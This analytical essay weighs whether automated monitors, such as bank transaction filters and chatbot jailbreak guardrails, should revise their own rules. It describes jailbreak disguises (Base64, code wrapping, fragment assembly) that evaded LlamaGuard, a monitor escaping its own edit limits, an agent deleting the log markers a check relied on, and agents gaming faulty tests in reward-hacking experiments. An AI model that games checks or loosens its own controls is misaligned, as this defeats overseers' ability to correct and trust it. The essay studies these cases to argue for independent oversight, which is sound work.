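Tightening a monitor can still lead a team to find fewer real cases. Suppose the team can review 200 alerts a month, and its filter raises 200, of which 20 are real. A tighter filter raises 400 alerts, of which 24 are real. If the team picks 200 of the 400 at random, it will find about 12 real cases instead of 20. Ranking the alerts well would reduce the loss, but the extra alerts help only if someone has time to read them.

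If the monitor can block actions, other people bear the cost of tightening it. With the earlier figures of $50 for a wrongly blocked payment and $1,000 for a missed fraud, a change that stops two more frauds and 100 more honest payments saves $2,000 and costs $5,000. Tightening can also forbid things that no one meant to forbid. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns from live traffic what normal website requests look like and blocks requests that don't fit. The learned rules stopped known attacks on fields with a narrow format, but false positives were the main limitation on free-text fields. A system like this that had only seen surnames made of plain letters could in effect create a new rule against names with apostrophes, such as O'Neill.

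Loosening rules can help a lot. The 98% drop in alerts that Teuwen and Zambon report came from making rules react to less, and it had almost no downside for a centre that cares only about successful attacks. Letting a monitor tighten rules on its own is reasonable if it only flags events and its reviewers have time to spare. A monitor that blocks events should have to pass the test by effect in both directions, with known cases that include permitted events as well as breaches.

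### Rules about changing rules

Legal philosophers have studied a similar problem for decades. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. Secondary rules include rules of change, which give a person or body the power to make new rules and repeal old ones. Hart thought that a society without rules of change could change its rules only through the slow growth and decay of custom.

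In a bank, the duty to report structuring is a primary rule, and the requirement that a compliance officer approve new filters is a rule of change. A monitor that is only allowed to tune has no power to change rules. But if its tuning gradually exempts restaurants, the rule as enforced changes the way a custom does, without anyone using a power to change it.

Rules of change can themselves change, which raises a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Alf Ross set out in a 1969 article in *Mind*. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution sets the procedure for amending it. Suppose the Danes follow section 88 to replace it with an easier procedure. The new procedure is valid only because section 88 authorized it. But section 88 made its own procedure the only valid one, so the new rule contradicts the source of its authority, and a valid argument can't have a conclusion that contradicts its premises.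 Ross answered that the legal system must rest on a deeper rule that section 88 can't amend: obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Hart had said that there is no contradiction if each procedure is valid for its own period.

Peter Suber, an American philosopher, took a different view in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He accepted that self-amendment is logically paradoxical but argued that law doesn't have to obey logic in this way. Countries do amend their amendment clauses, and the result is law because officials and citizens accept it. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some rules start as "immutable", but the players can make them ordinary by a unanimous vote and then change them like any other.

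Software can amend its own rules without anyone resolving the paradox. It overwrites the old limit, and unlike in Suber's account, no public has to accept the result. Suppose a monitor may move any threshold by at most 5% a month, and the 5% is stored in a file that the monitor can edit. The monitor can raise the limit to 50% and then move a threshold by 50%, obeying the limit in force at each step.

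Applying the limit to itself only delays this. If the monitor may raise the 5% limit by at most 5% of its value in the first month, the limit can reach 5.25%. The next month, it can rise by 5.25% of its value. If the monitor makes the largest allowed increase every month, the limit is about 11% after a year. After 22 months it is about 120%, so the monitor could more than double a threshold in one step, and after two years it is over 900%.

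The limit therefore has to be kept where the monitor can't edit it, just as Nasdaq's exchange rules set the bounds on an order type whose waiting time an AI system adjusts. Anything that could change the limit's effect needs the same protection. A monitor that can't edit the 5% could still get around it by relabelling a threshold as another kind of setting, or by deleting the three structurers from the known cases.

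## The argument for letting monitors change their own controls

If a monitor can't edit its own limits, people have to keep those limits up to date, and they often don't. In May 2022, a Citigroup control on share prices still had the setting that staff had chosen for the market turmoil of March 2020. Delays like this are the main reason for letting monitors revise their own controls. The argument goes like this:

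1. The conduct that a monitor watches for changes.
2. A fixed control gets worse as the conduct changes.
3. People revise controls too slowly, or at too great a cost.
4. The monitor holds the information needed to revise them.
5. So the firm should let the monitor revise its own controls.

### How much conduct changes

Attacks on chatbots change especially fast. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a chatbot answer a request that it would normally refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. The most common wordings changed over that period as users found and shared new ones. The researchers simulated about three quarters of the jailbreaks by sampling from archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing website, favouring prompts with the most votes or the fastest-rising vote totals. The pace of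 change in their data is therefore partly an estimate.

Honest people change their habits too. In April 2017, TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone. Its customers went on to move more than $75 billion that way, according to the Justice Department's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024). Suspicious Zelle payments tend to be smaller and more numerous than the suspicious wire transfers that the bank's monitor already looked for.

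Some breaches always look the same, though. A cash deposit of $12,000 is over the reporting threshold whoever makes it, and a $444 billion share order will always be enormous. Breaches stop matching a control mainly when the monitor relies on indirect signs, such as the wording of a prompt or the name of an attachment. The argument is therefore much stronger for a jailbreak filter than for a limit on order size.

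### How fixed controls fail

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of their data and did not update it afterward. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, a rate that was still low but more than 25 times higher.

A control can also fail suddenly when it meets something unfamiliar. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, on 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. They then disguised each request in three ways. LlamaGuard blocked 50% when the prompt made the chatbot assemble the request from fragments, 20% when program code surrounded the request, and 12% when the request was in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. This was a single test of one version of LlamaGuard, so it doesn't measure how quickly new disguises appear.

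TD Bank's monitor failed on Zelle for a more mundane reason. In August 2020, the bank added Zelle payments to two existing filters for wire transfers. The filters flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle capped personal customers at $10,000 in any 30 days, so almost nobody could set the filters off.

However, a control gets worse over time only to the extent that it depends on what breaches look like. Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they never retrained. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, this detector replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and keeps the wording around it. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the detector classifies the wording as a jailbreak, however strange it looks.

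This second detector performed equally well throughout the ten months. The researchers also tried it on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in their data. It caught 79% and 51% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, while a detector that retrained itself every week caught 14% and 10%. On ordinary jailbreaks it did somewhat worse than the self-training detector, and it works only after the chatbot has written an answer. Even so, a firm can sometimes avoid constant revision by testing for what the rule forbids rather than for the usual signs of it.

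### TD Bank's eight years without an update

TD Bank is an example of people revising a monitor too slowly. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new filters to its transaction monitoring and made no substantive changes to existing ones. The bank and its US parent pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

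Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transactions. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

But the delay was largely the bank's choice. Around 2011, the bank stopped monitoring domestic electronic transfers and most checks. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, its managers rejected or ignored staff proposals to cover them. In 2016, staff began work on filters for high-risk customers. Executives paused the project for lack of resources, revived it, and then paused it again partly because of cost. The bank expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, which managers called the "flat cost paradigm".

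A consultant reported in 2021 that old technology also made new filters hard to add. The bank did make some changes, and the Justice Department says almost all of them reduced the number of alerts and so the cost of reviewing them. The bank removed at least nine filters during the period. In 2011, it had also switched off several filters for large business cash deposits, intending to recalibrate them, and it left them off until late 2022.

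Supporters of self-revising monitors could reply that such monitors solve this problem. If a monitor had standing authority to update its thresholds, updates wouldn't depend on staff winning an argument about the budget every year. That might have helped with Zelle, where staff knew the thresholds were wrong but couldn't get anyone to fix them.

A self-adjusting monitor probably wouldn't have helped much elsewhere, because the same managers would have set its goal. For transactions with high-risk countries, they approved only threshold changes that wouldn't increase the number of false positives. A monitor built to that standard would have cut alerts faster than the staff did. It would also have had no data on the 92% of transactions that the bank never fed into it.

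### What happens when compliance work gets cheap

Most firms find compliance expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that complying with financial-crime rules costs $61 billion a year in the US and Canada. They argue that AI agents will be able to do more and more computer-based compliance work cheaply and on their own. Agents could track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, test systems for weaknesses and file reports. If the amount of regulation stayed the same, the cost of complying would fall.

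O'Keefe and Frazier are mainly interested in laws about AI itself, and they don't expect compliance costs to reach zero. Some tasks inherently need people, such as tests in which they try to break a system by hand. And if a law made developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their best models, automation wouldn't reduce the cost of the wait.

This forecast supports letting monitors change their own rules, because it makes human revision look slow and expensive by comparison. But it also supports keeping human approval. If software can draft and test a new filter cheaply, a person only has to check the result, so keeping that person involved costs much less than it used to. TD Bank's managers postponed one project because new filters meant "new data and a lot of work effort". An AI agent could remove much of that effort without the authority to put the filter into force.

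O'Keefe and Frazier's own proposal keeps a similar division. They suggest laws that take effect only once an automated tool can do the compliance work accurately and cheaply. In their example, the US Secretary of Commerce decides whether a tool is good enough.

### A guardrail that retrains in a day

The best evidence on speed comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen security company that sells a guardrail for chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a group of AI agents that has been the company's main way of updating the guardrail since April 2026. Two of the authors work at Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so this is largely a company's account of its own product.

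SESG deals with two kinds of failure. One is a new disguise for a familiar request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese. The other is a harmful subject that the guardrail never learned about, such as help with gambling. One round of updating works like this:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail is missing something. They write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.
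2. A generation agent writes about 4,000 training examples in about five hours, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a disguise, it works out the rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests that staff have already labelled. For a new subject, it imitates the examples and adds harmless messages on the same subject, so that the guardrail can't simply react to the topic.
3. A validation agent checks the examples and sends faulty ones back for repair. It then runs the current guardrail eight times on each example, and keeps all those that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
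4. A third agent trains a new version on these examples and on those kept from earlier rounds, which takes about six hours, and then tests it.

The new version goes into service if it scores well on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one, though allowing that loss could let the guardrail drift. If it falls slightly short, the agent gives it an extra stage of training. If it does badly, the round starts again with new examples, and after a second failure staff take over.

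A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training. When Sangfor's staff labelled the examples and retrained the guardrail by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours. These figures don't include the time before anyone noticed the threat, which could be much longer.

From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, and SESG closed 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language for which the agents couldn't write good examples. Sangfor's staff had previously handled at most three or four threats a month, so they would have left at least seven of the 15 open after two months. Human revision was too slow for this company, and SESG was faster because it automated the labelling and retraining.

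### What the monitor can learn from its own records

A monitor has a record of every event it has checked and the score it gave each one. Piet and colleagues tested whether such a record is enough to retrain a detector. They trained one on a month of prompts labelled by people, then retrained it each week on new prompts it had labelled itself.

When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. A version that received correct labels from people every week also caught 99.7%, so in this case human labels did not improve the detection rate after the first month. A version that never retrained caught 95.8%.

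The method works because most new jailbreaks resemble old ones. The detector labels a slight variation correctly, learns from it, and can then recognize one a little further from the original. If a jailbreak resembles nothing in the data, the detector labels it harmless and next week's training reinforces the mistake.

Starting with few human labels has a similar effect. When people labelled only the first week, and the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of 0.3%, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when retrained on human labels. When retrained every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as without retraining. The study also assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it.

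SESG instead compares the guardrail's recorded answers with the correct ones to find out whether it blocks too little or too much. On gambling, the March 2026 version caught only 43% of harmful messages. On requests disguised as role-play, it caught 97% but also blocked 67% of harmless messages. SESG chooses the mix of easy examples to correct this imbalance. When Ming and colleagues reversed the mix for gambling, the retrained guardrail wrongly blocked 8% of harmless messages instead of 1.5%. The guardrail's errors were therefore useful for retraining it, but SESG could identify them only because the correct answers came from another source.

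The results were very good. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of breaches caught. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows scores for AdaptiveGuard, the rival system that Yang and colleagues built to update itself after release.

| Threat | Sangfor's guardrail, March 2026 | The same guardrail after six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
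| False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.56 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 60.96 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Requests disguised as role-play | 84.13 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

Ming and colleagues drew these tests mainly from Sangfor's own traffic, which might have favoured their system. But the guardrail also improved on three published attacks that it hadn't trained on. For example, its score rose from 71 to 92 on an attack that uses formal logic. Its scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or rose.

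AdaptiveGuard's score of 18.80 is about what a monitor would get if all its alerts were correct but it caught only one breach in ten. It scored this low because it updates itself only when a prompt is unusually far from the prompts it trained on. A request in Base64 is far enough from ordinary English to trigger an update, but a false claim about a territory inside a question about hot pot looks like any other question. The distance check never flagged either kind of misinformation, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them.

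Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to defend against jailbreaks, and in their own tests it typically needed only two updates to reach its best score on a new one. But those tests used only the 992 jailbreak prompts, out of 1,050, that its detector had already recognized as unusual, so they measured only how well it learns from failures it notices. A monitor can't learn from the failures it misses, just as a bank's filter gets no feedback on a deposit it never flagged.

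SESG avoided this problem with outside help. Sangfor learned of new harmful subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. Its staff learned of new disguises from client feedback, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums.

SESG has one detector of its own for unfamiliar subjects. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the training data and sends any cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations to the staff. The detector can't determine whether a new subject should be forbidden, so the staff decide whether the cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

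Banks can also look for what their monitors miss through threshold testing, in which analysts examine activity just below a filter's threshold to see whether the bank should have reported it. TD Bank did this for only one of its roughly 40 filters between 2018 and 2022, so even a monitor with full authority to revise itself would have had little evidence of what its filters missed.

### Drafting a revision and approving it

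Revising a control can mean drafting a new version or putting one into force. Almost all the evidence for speed is about drafting. SESG writes the examples, retrains the guardrail and tests it, but Sangfor's staff decide what counts as a breach. For gambling, they specified that coaching someone to bet is a breach and that discussing gambling as a social problem isn't. SESG then applied that distinction to thousands of examples.

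SESG does have some power of approval, since a new version can go into service by passing the tests. Ming and colleagues mention a "release review" but list only two human tasks, confirming threats and taking over when SESG fails. They chose to keep human confirmation rather than try to automate it, partly because it makes it hard for attackers to corrupt the guardrail with misleading examples.

Uber leaves more of the approval to people. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the guardrail on the company's customer-facing AI agents, which checks requests and replies against lists of what each agent may and may not do. They agree that a fixed guardrail is unlikely to stay effective, and they use live traffic to find gaps in the lists. But those findings never change an active policy automatically, and whoever proposes a change can't approve it.

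Human approval need not add much delay. If someone at Sangfor spent two more hours checking each new version before release, a round would take 18 to 26 hours instead of 16 to 24, still far less than 40 to 90. The wait matters more when damage builds up within minutes, or when a monitor makes hundreds of small changes a day. Reviewers faced with that many changes would probably approve nearly all of them without reading them, as Claude Code's users did with its permission prompts.

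The argument gives firms a good reason to let software draft and test revisions wherever conduct changes quickly. It supports letting the monitor approve those revisions only if the monitor evaluates its own revisions at least as well as a reviewer would, or if waiting for review does more harm than the review prevents.

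## The argument that no monitor should set its own rules

A monitor may draft good revisions and still be the wrong party to approve them. Objections to self-revision concern who judges a change, by what standard, who is accountable for it, and how much the people being monitored can influence it. Some of these objections rule out self-revision, but others only require independent final approval.

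### Judging one's own cause

Courts don't let judges hear cases in which they have a stake, and accountants apply a similar principle called separation of duties, under which no single person controls every step of a transaction. David Clark and David Wilson made the principle central to commercial computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, a company buying goods has different people authorize the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and approve the payment, so it would take a conspiracy to pay for goods that never arrived. They extended the idea to software by saying that anyone who certifies a program for use on the company's live data should not also be able to run it.

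If a monitor writes, tests, activates and runs a new filter, it does every job that Clark and Wilson wanted to keep apart.

An older set of requirements comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, which described a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read or change data. The mechanism must be tamperproof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson was worried about tampering by the programs under control, so a monitor that edits itself doesn't obviously break the first requirement. But it does make the third much harder to meet, because an analysis of one version may not hold for the next.

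Defenders of self-revision can reply that these safeguards exist because people steal, do favours and protect their reputations, whereas software has no self-interest. A filter that screens cash transactions gains nothing by letting a launderer through and has no personal ties to customers.

But a monitor that revises its own rules needs a measure of whether a revision is an improvement, and that measure can bias it much as self-interest biases a person. Suppose a wasted review costs a bank $50 and a missed launderer does $1,000 of harm. By the same arithmetic as for blocking, the monitor should flag any deposit that is more than about 5% likely to be laundering. But suppose its performance score counts only a twentieth of the harm, because most missed cases never come to light. A miss then costs $50 in the score, the same as a wasted review, so the monitor scores best by flagging only deposits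 that are more than 50% likely to be laundering. If the score counts only false alerts, the monitor scores best by flagging nothing.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a similar case in an experiment with an AI system that rewrites its own code to do better on tests. When the researchers gave it the task of no longer making up results for tools it hadn't run, one version scored well by removing the log markers that the check relied on. The paper suggests building a part that the system can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to what Anderson asked for.

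Separation of duties can also exist only on paper. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that in 2008 U.S. Bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that the bank had not properly validated Searchspace, its commercial transaction-monitoring software. In 2010, the OCC found that the person who had since validated it wasn't independent, because his main job involved the same system.

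After that, the employee who managed Searchspace wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to sign that they made sense. He assured the colleague that signing didn't count as validating anything. He said a proper outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" and, until a regulator insisted on one, "you are sufficient". A second AI model that approved a monitor's changes by reading the monitor's own report would be a similarly weak check.

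### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank's monitoring also shows how a measure of workload can displace the rule a monitor is supposed to enforce, here the duty to report suspicious transactions. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set its monitoring software, Searchspace, to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and it capped the six filters that produced the most alerts. It based the caps on the number of staff. As late as 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

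A monitor that flags a fixed number of cases, unlike one that flags every case above a threshold, becomes less sensitive when violations increase. Suppose a monitor ranks deposits by how suspicious they look and passes the top 200 to analysts each month. If the number of launderers doubles, the analysts still receive 200 alerts, and some deposits that would have made the list in an ordinary month are left out.

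The bank also suppressed alerts by having its filters ignore an account for 90 days after it set off an alert, however suspicious its later activity was. A 2013 review of only three filters found that this had hidden about 6,888 alerts that were worth investigating.

From 2007, staff ran threshold tests on activity just outside the caps, so they knew what the caps were missing. In the year to November 2011, an average of half the transactions they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives a range of 25% to 80% for these tests. Ignoring cases with a 50% chance of being reportable makes sense only if missing a reportable case is no worse than a wasted review. The employees responsible asked for lower thresholds and more investigators, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

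Officials also hid the caps from the OCC, which had repeatedly warned the bank against tailoring its monitoring to the size of its staff. In 2013, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer removed those references.

The bank later re-examined several six-month periods and filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of transactions. Alert suppression accounted for 1,528 of the reports, and the rest came from other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by people who weren't customers. In February 2018, prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies but agreed to defer the case for two years, and the company accepted a $528 million penalty. The Federal Reserve (2018) fined it another $15 million. FinCEN's penalty was $185 million, but it counted most of that as paid through the settlement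 with prosecutors. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total at $613 million.

Two years later, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN had never before penalized a bank compliance officer for that kind of failure, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*.

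People, not Searchspace, did all of this, including choosing the caps and cancelling the tests. The case might therefore look like an argument against budget-minded managers that has little to do with self-revising monitors.

Automation could produce the same outcome without anyone deciding on it. At U.S. Bank, somebody had to set each cap, and other people objected. The anti-money-laundering officer wrote in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". Employees kept asking for changes, and their memos later became evidence. If a monitor were designed to reduce the share of alerts that analysts dismiss, it could raise its thresholds a little each month until they had the same effect as the caps, and nobody would have a reason to write a memo. If it also controlled the testing, it could improve its score by dropping the tests, since they take up analysts' time.

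On the other hand, software doesn't edit presentations to protect itself. A complete log of threshold changes, open to the OCC, would have exposed the caps years earlier. Automation could remove some of the people who might object while leaving a better record of what happened. That record helps only if someone outside the chain of command reads it and has evidence of what the monitor missed.

### Who answers for a rule that no person wrote

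Regulators have already considered an outright ban on changes like U.S. Bank's. In December 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a regulation on transaction monitoring, known as Part 504. The department's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which compares the proposed and final texts, includes the original ban. The proposal barred institutions from changing their monitoring "to avoid or minimize filing suspicious activity reports", or because they lacked the resources to review their alerts. The second part describes U.S. Bank's caps almost exactly.

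The final rule removed the ban, as *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (Fisch and Boucher, 2016) confirms. Many institutions had complained that the ban would stop them from using technology to reduce alerts about innocent customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule*. Institutions must instead document any area that needs material improvement and what they are doing about it, and keep the documents ready for inspection. In the version published by Justia, current to March 2024, they must also have procedures to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

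The proposed ban depended on motive. A bank could have raised the lower limit of its filter from $7,000 to $8,000 to spare honest shopkeepers, but not to spare its analysts. A monitor that revises itself has no motive for an examiner to investigate. The nearest equivalent is its goal, and a goal such as "fewer dismissed alerts" sounds legitimate even if pursuing it also reduces the number of reports. For such a monitor, a rule about the effects of a change would be more useful than one about the reasons for it.

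Part 504 does settle who is formally responsible. Each year, either the whole board or one or more senior officers must state that they have reviewed the necessary documents, have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the monitoring program complies, and believe to the best of their knowledge that it does. The institution must also have qualified people in charge of designing, testing and analysing the program, including any automated part. These duties apply regardless of who or what wrote a particular filter, so a bank that buys its monitor from a vendor is responsible for filters that none of its employees wrote.

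The people who sign the yearly statement may be unable to know what they are signing for. If a monitor adjusts its thresholds every night, the statement covers 365 versions. The proposal called for "easily understandable" documentation of what the monitor looks for and why, but the final rule dropped those two words. Documenting a threshold can be as simple as recording the figure and the reason for it, but it may be impossible to write down why a retrained model looks for what it does.

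The final rule also softened the personal consequences of signing. Under the proposal, the chief compliance officer or an equivalent would have signed alone and could have faced criminal penalties for an incorrect or false statement. The final rule lets the board sign instead and doesn't mention criminal penalties.

Personal liability is harder to establish when nobody knew about a change. FinCEN emphasized that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine about the caps. If a monitor gradually stopped flagging restaurants and no one at the bank noticed, no one would give such warnings. The bank itself might still be liable, because in a civil case under the Bank Secrecy Act the government can prove a willful violation by showing reckless disregard or willful blindness. Letting a monitor reduce its own alerts for years without checking what it missed could well qualify. FinCEN had already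 told banks that it considered alert caps based on staffing to be reckless.

The accountability objection requires a named person who could have understood the change and had the power to refuse it, but it doesn't require a person to write every rule. The named person might approve each change, or might approve in advance a range within which the monitor can adjust the rules. If the monitor makes changes that nobody can understand, or makes them faster than anyone can check, the firm still pays the fine but nobody can prevent the violation.

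### Influence from those under watch

An adaptive monitor learns from events produced by the people and programs it watches, so they can shape what it comes to treat as normal. A monitor's verdicts can also change how those people and programs behave.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this second kind of influence in 17 experiments on AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents that couldn't finish the task honestly to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label. In most of these team experiments, an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed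 the tests the agents could see.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No one else's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
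| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments with somewhat different designs, all using the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The gap between 4% and 94% is far too large for the differences in design to explain.

Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. But permission can't fully explain the cheating, because many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. A teammate's cheat also shows the agent how to pass a test that honest code fails.

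Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one agent that always cheated in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The worry is that if a self-revising monitor mistakenly passes one breach, many more could follow and make up a larger part of its training data. The monitor might then start to classify breaches as ordinary conduct. Vaid didn't test this, since the automatic check stayed the same throughout, and the paper leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a training set. However, the self-training jailbreak detector could reinforce its own mistakes, which is some evidence that retraining could have this effect.

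The experiments are also limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Most bank customers can't see how the monitor treated other customers, so breaches would probably spread more slowly among them than among agents with a shared record.

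These experiments give a good reason to revise monitors quickly. The check could not change, and it kept accepting cheats because nobody repaired the faulty test, even though honest agents were reporting the fault. A supporter of self-revision could argue that a monitor able to act on those reports could have corrected the test. But the reports come from the agents being monitored, and a dishonest agent could just as easily report that a sound test was faulty, so someone has to compare the report with what the rule was meant to require.

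Someone should make that comparison before a more lenient version goes live, because withdrawing it afterwards might not undo the effects. In Vaid's experiment, announcing that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat. A warning also did much less good once the check had accepted the cheat than when the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The same reasoning applies to a monitor if those it watches can see its verdicts and copy each other.

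### Where an independent approver is enough

The objections about self-judgment and corrupted measures rule out two kinds of self-revision. A monitor should not be able to change the goal used to judge whether its revisions are improvements. It should also have no power over the tests, logs and limits that people use to check it. After either kind of change, a harmful revision could look like a success, and the evidence needed to correct it might no longer exist.

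For the same reasons, ordinary changes to thresholds and filters need an approver who is independent in more than job title. Many people at U.S. Bank had authority over Searchspace, but the bank's senior compliance officials worked within the same staffing limits that had led to the caps, and the colleague who signed the validations saw only what the software's manager had written. An approver needs a different measure of success from the monitor's, and evidence that the monitor didn't select, such as a sample of the events it didn't flag.

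Accountability does not require banning monitors from rewriting their own rules, because a firm can name someone who understands the changes and can stop them, even if software drafts every one.

How much it matters that monitored people can influence a monitor's rules depends on who those people are. Some people deliberately try to get past jailbreak filters and fraud monitors, so a monitor that learns from their behaviour shouldn't put more lenient rules into force without outside review. This is much less of a problem for a limit that catches typing errors in share orders, because traders don't usually make those errors to change the limit. A firm could reasonably give that monitor more freedom, provided that someone else sets the largest order it may ever allow.

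## Letting a monitor change settings within limits fixed in advance

An independent approver can set change limits in advance instead of reviewing every change. For example, a bank's compliance officer could decide once that the lower limit of the cash filter may be anywhere from $6,000 to $8,000, and let the monitor choose within that range. The monitor can't edit the change limits. If they are too wide, it can do serious harm while staying within them, and if they are too narrow, it can't use what it learns.

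### How much freedom to give

Economists have studied the same problem inside companies, where a manager often knows more than the owner but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström analysed it in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, the owner can't use bonuses to correct the manager's choices and can only set a list of permitted ones, from which the manager picks a favourite. Broadly, the closer their aims are, the longer the list should be.

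In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out when the best list of permitted choices is a simple range, and found cases in which the owner does better by forbidding some choices in the middle. A gap can help because a manager who would like to exaggerate a little must then either be honest or exaggerate a lot.

In the standard example, a range works best. Suppose a monitor gives each event a score from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold. The right threshold changes every month and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The monitor can work it out from its data, but the firm can't. The monitor always aims for a threshold that is too high by an amount b, because that maximizes its performance score. In the earlier example, where the performance score counted only a twentieth of the harm from missed laundering, the monitor aimed for 50% when the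 right threshold was about 5%, so b was about 0.45.

We measure the firm's loss by the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. If the firm allows no changes, the best fixed threshold is 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the monitor full freedom, the error is b every month, so the squared error is b². Full freedom is therefore better than a fixed threshold when b is below about 0.29.

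The firm can also set a cap, c. In months when the right threshold is below c − b, the cap makes no difference and the error is b. In the other months, the monitor sets the threshold at c. The average squared error is:

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

Raising c slightly changes this total at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap can also be found without calculus. In the months when the cap applies, the threshold is always c, so c should equal the average of the right thresholds in those months. They range from c − b to 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2, which equals c when c = 1 − b. With this cap, the average squared error is b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 1/2. If b is above 1/2, the firm should fix the threshold at 0.5.

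| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with the best fixed threshold | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Squared error with full freedom | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Squared error with the best cap | 0.0087 | 0.075 |
| The best cap | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of months spent at the cap | 20% | 80% |

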